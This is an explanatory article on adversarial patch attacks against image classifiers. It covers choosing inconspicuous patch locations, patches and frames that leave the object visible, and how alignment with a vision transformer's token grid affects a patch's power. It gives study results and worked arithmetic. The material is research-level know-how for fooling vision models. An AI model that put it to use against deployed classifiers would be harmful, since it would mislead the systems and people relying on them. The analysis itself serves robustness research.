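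People notice changes in smooth areas more easily than in detailed textures. Suppose a smooth window has an average importance of 0.8 and a visibility of 10, while a textured one has 0.4 and 2. Dividing importance by visibility gives 0.08 and 0.2, so the attack places the patch in the textured window, even though that window matters less to the classifier.

Dutta and Zhang used 84×84 patches, which cover 14% of the image, to make four ImageNet networks classify images as "toaster". Their attack succeeded on 99.1% to 99.6% of images. Two older attacks use conspicuous patches. Google Patch succeeded on 97.9% to 100% of images and LaVAN on 93.6% to 100%, so the new method had little room to improve the success rate.

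This patch attack's main advantage is that people rarely notice the patches. In one study, 28 participants picked out the altered image 4.2% of the time on average, compared with 94.5% for a gradient attack that limited each change to 16/255. Position is only part of the reason, because the patch attack also keeps each pixel's basic colour and limits visible changes while optimising the pattern.

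### Attacks that leave the object alone

LaVAN, published by Karmon, Zoran and Goldberg in 2018, is an early challenge to the idea that patches work only by covering the object. Pintor and colleagues describe it as placing small patches in parts of the image that contain no other objects, where a patch that worked only by covering the object would be useless. Dutta and Zhang report high success rates for LaVAN, but their patches were large, so those results don't test the idea.

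The test by Fendley and colleagues gives more direct evidence. Patches trained for the least salient positions produced the target class 88.5% of the time in the middle group when tested there. A patch in such a position hides little evidence for the true class, so its pattern must cause most of the effect. It may still cover part of the object, since the researchers chose positions by saliency and not by the object's outline. The query-based attack described earlier avoided the object by changing only pixels outside its bounding box, and it still fooled networks on more than 90% of images, but it could change a much larger area.

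A patch in the background can fool a classifier because the network combines information from the whole image. The receptive fields of its later units are large enough to include both the patch and the object. The patch can then add enough evidence for another class to outweigh the evidence from the object, even though the object remains fully visible.

However, Rao and colleagues found that a patch in the corner doesn't work equally well on every network. An 8×8 patch fixed near the top left corner raised the error rate of an ordinary CIFAR-10 network to 99.9%, but raised that of a traffic-sign network only from 2.7% to 12.5%. Patches at random positions outside the centre raised the traffic-sign network's error rate to 95.4%. A patch in the corner probably misses most of a round sign, while many CIFAR-10 objects reach close to the edges. The traffic-sign network may also have learned to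 ignore the corners, since they rarely help to tell signs apart.

A perturbation confined to the image border also leaves the object visible. Rao and colleagues describe "adversarial frames", which add an optimised strip around a picture. On a 224×224 image, a frame three pixels wide has 2,652 pixels, slightly more than a 50×50 patch. The frame usually covers very little of the object, so any large effect must come mainly from its pattern.

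But squares help the Square Attack because they fully cover many filter positions, and a thin frame lacks this advantage. A 3×3 filter fits entirely inside a 50×50 patch at 48 × 48 = 2,304 positions, but inside the frame at only 884. In the experiment by Ozbulak and colleagues, perturbations confined to a much wider frame likewise had to be longer than those in the centre. Attacking the border is therefore less efficient, but it can work without touching the object.

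### Alignment with a transformer's grid

In a vision transformer, a patch's effect can depend on its position relative to the input grid as well as to the object. A common version, ViT-B/16, divides a 224×224-pixel image into a 14×14 grid of 196 squares, each 16×16 pixels. Its first layer turns the 768 colour values in each square into a list of numbers called a token, and later layers exchange information between tokens.

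A 16×16 patch that lines up with this grid covers one whole square, so the attacker controls that square's token completely. If the patch is shifted eight pixels both horizontally and vertically, it covers a quarter of each of four squares. The other three quarters of each square still come from the original image, which limits how far the attacker can change any one token.

The table shows how many squares a patch covers completely at the best and worst alignment. The last row uses the 4×4 squares of Swin, a transformer that Dutta and Zhang attacked.

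| Patch | Grid square | Best alignment | Worst alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16×16 | 16×16 | 1 | 0 |
| 32×32 | 16×16 | 4 | 1 |
| 50×50 | 16×16 | 9 | 4 |
| 84×84 | 16×16 | 25 | 16 |
| 84×84 | 4×4 | 441 | 400 |

Alignment with the grid should therefore matter most when the patch is about as large as a grid square. Dutta and Zhang fooled both Swin networks on more than 99% of images, even though their placement rule ignores the grid. This is unsurprising, since an 84×84 patch completely covers at least 400 of Swin's squares wherever it lies.

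A patch that covers one whole token can affect a transformer more than a patch that covers a quarter of each of four tokens, because attention gives each token a weight that grows exponentially with a score. Suppose an attacker can raise the score of a fully controlled token to 8 while the other 195 stay at 0. That token then receives e⁸/(e⁸ + 195), or 94%, of the total weight. If controlling a quarter of a token raises its score by only 2, four such tokens together receive 4e²/(4e² + 192), or 13%. The two patches could have the same total effect if the network simply added up the effects of all tokens.

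The example shows only why alignment could matter, because its scores are invented and a real network has many attention layers. Convolutional networks should be less sensitive to such small shifts because their filters usually overlap. In PatchMap's preliminary test on ResNet-50, moving the patch two pixels at a time gave practically the same results as moving it one pixel at a time. Moving a 16×16 patch across a uniform background in single-pixel steps would directly test whether alignment matters for ViT-B/16. If it does, the patch's success should rise and fall every 16 pixels.
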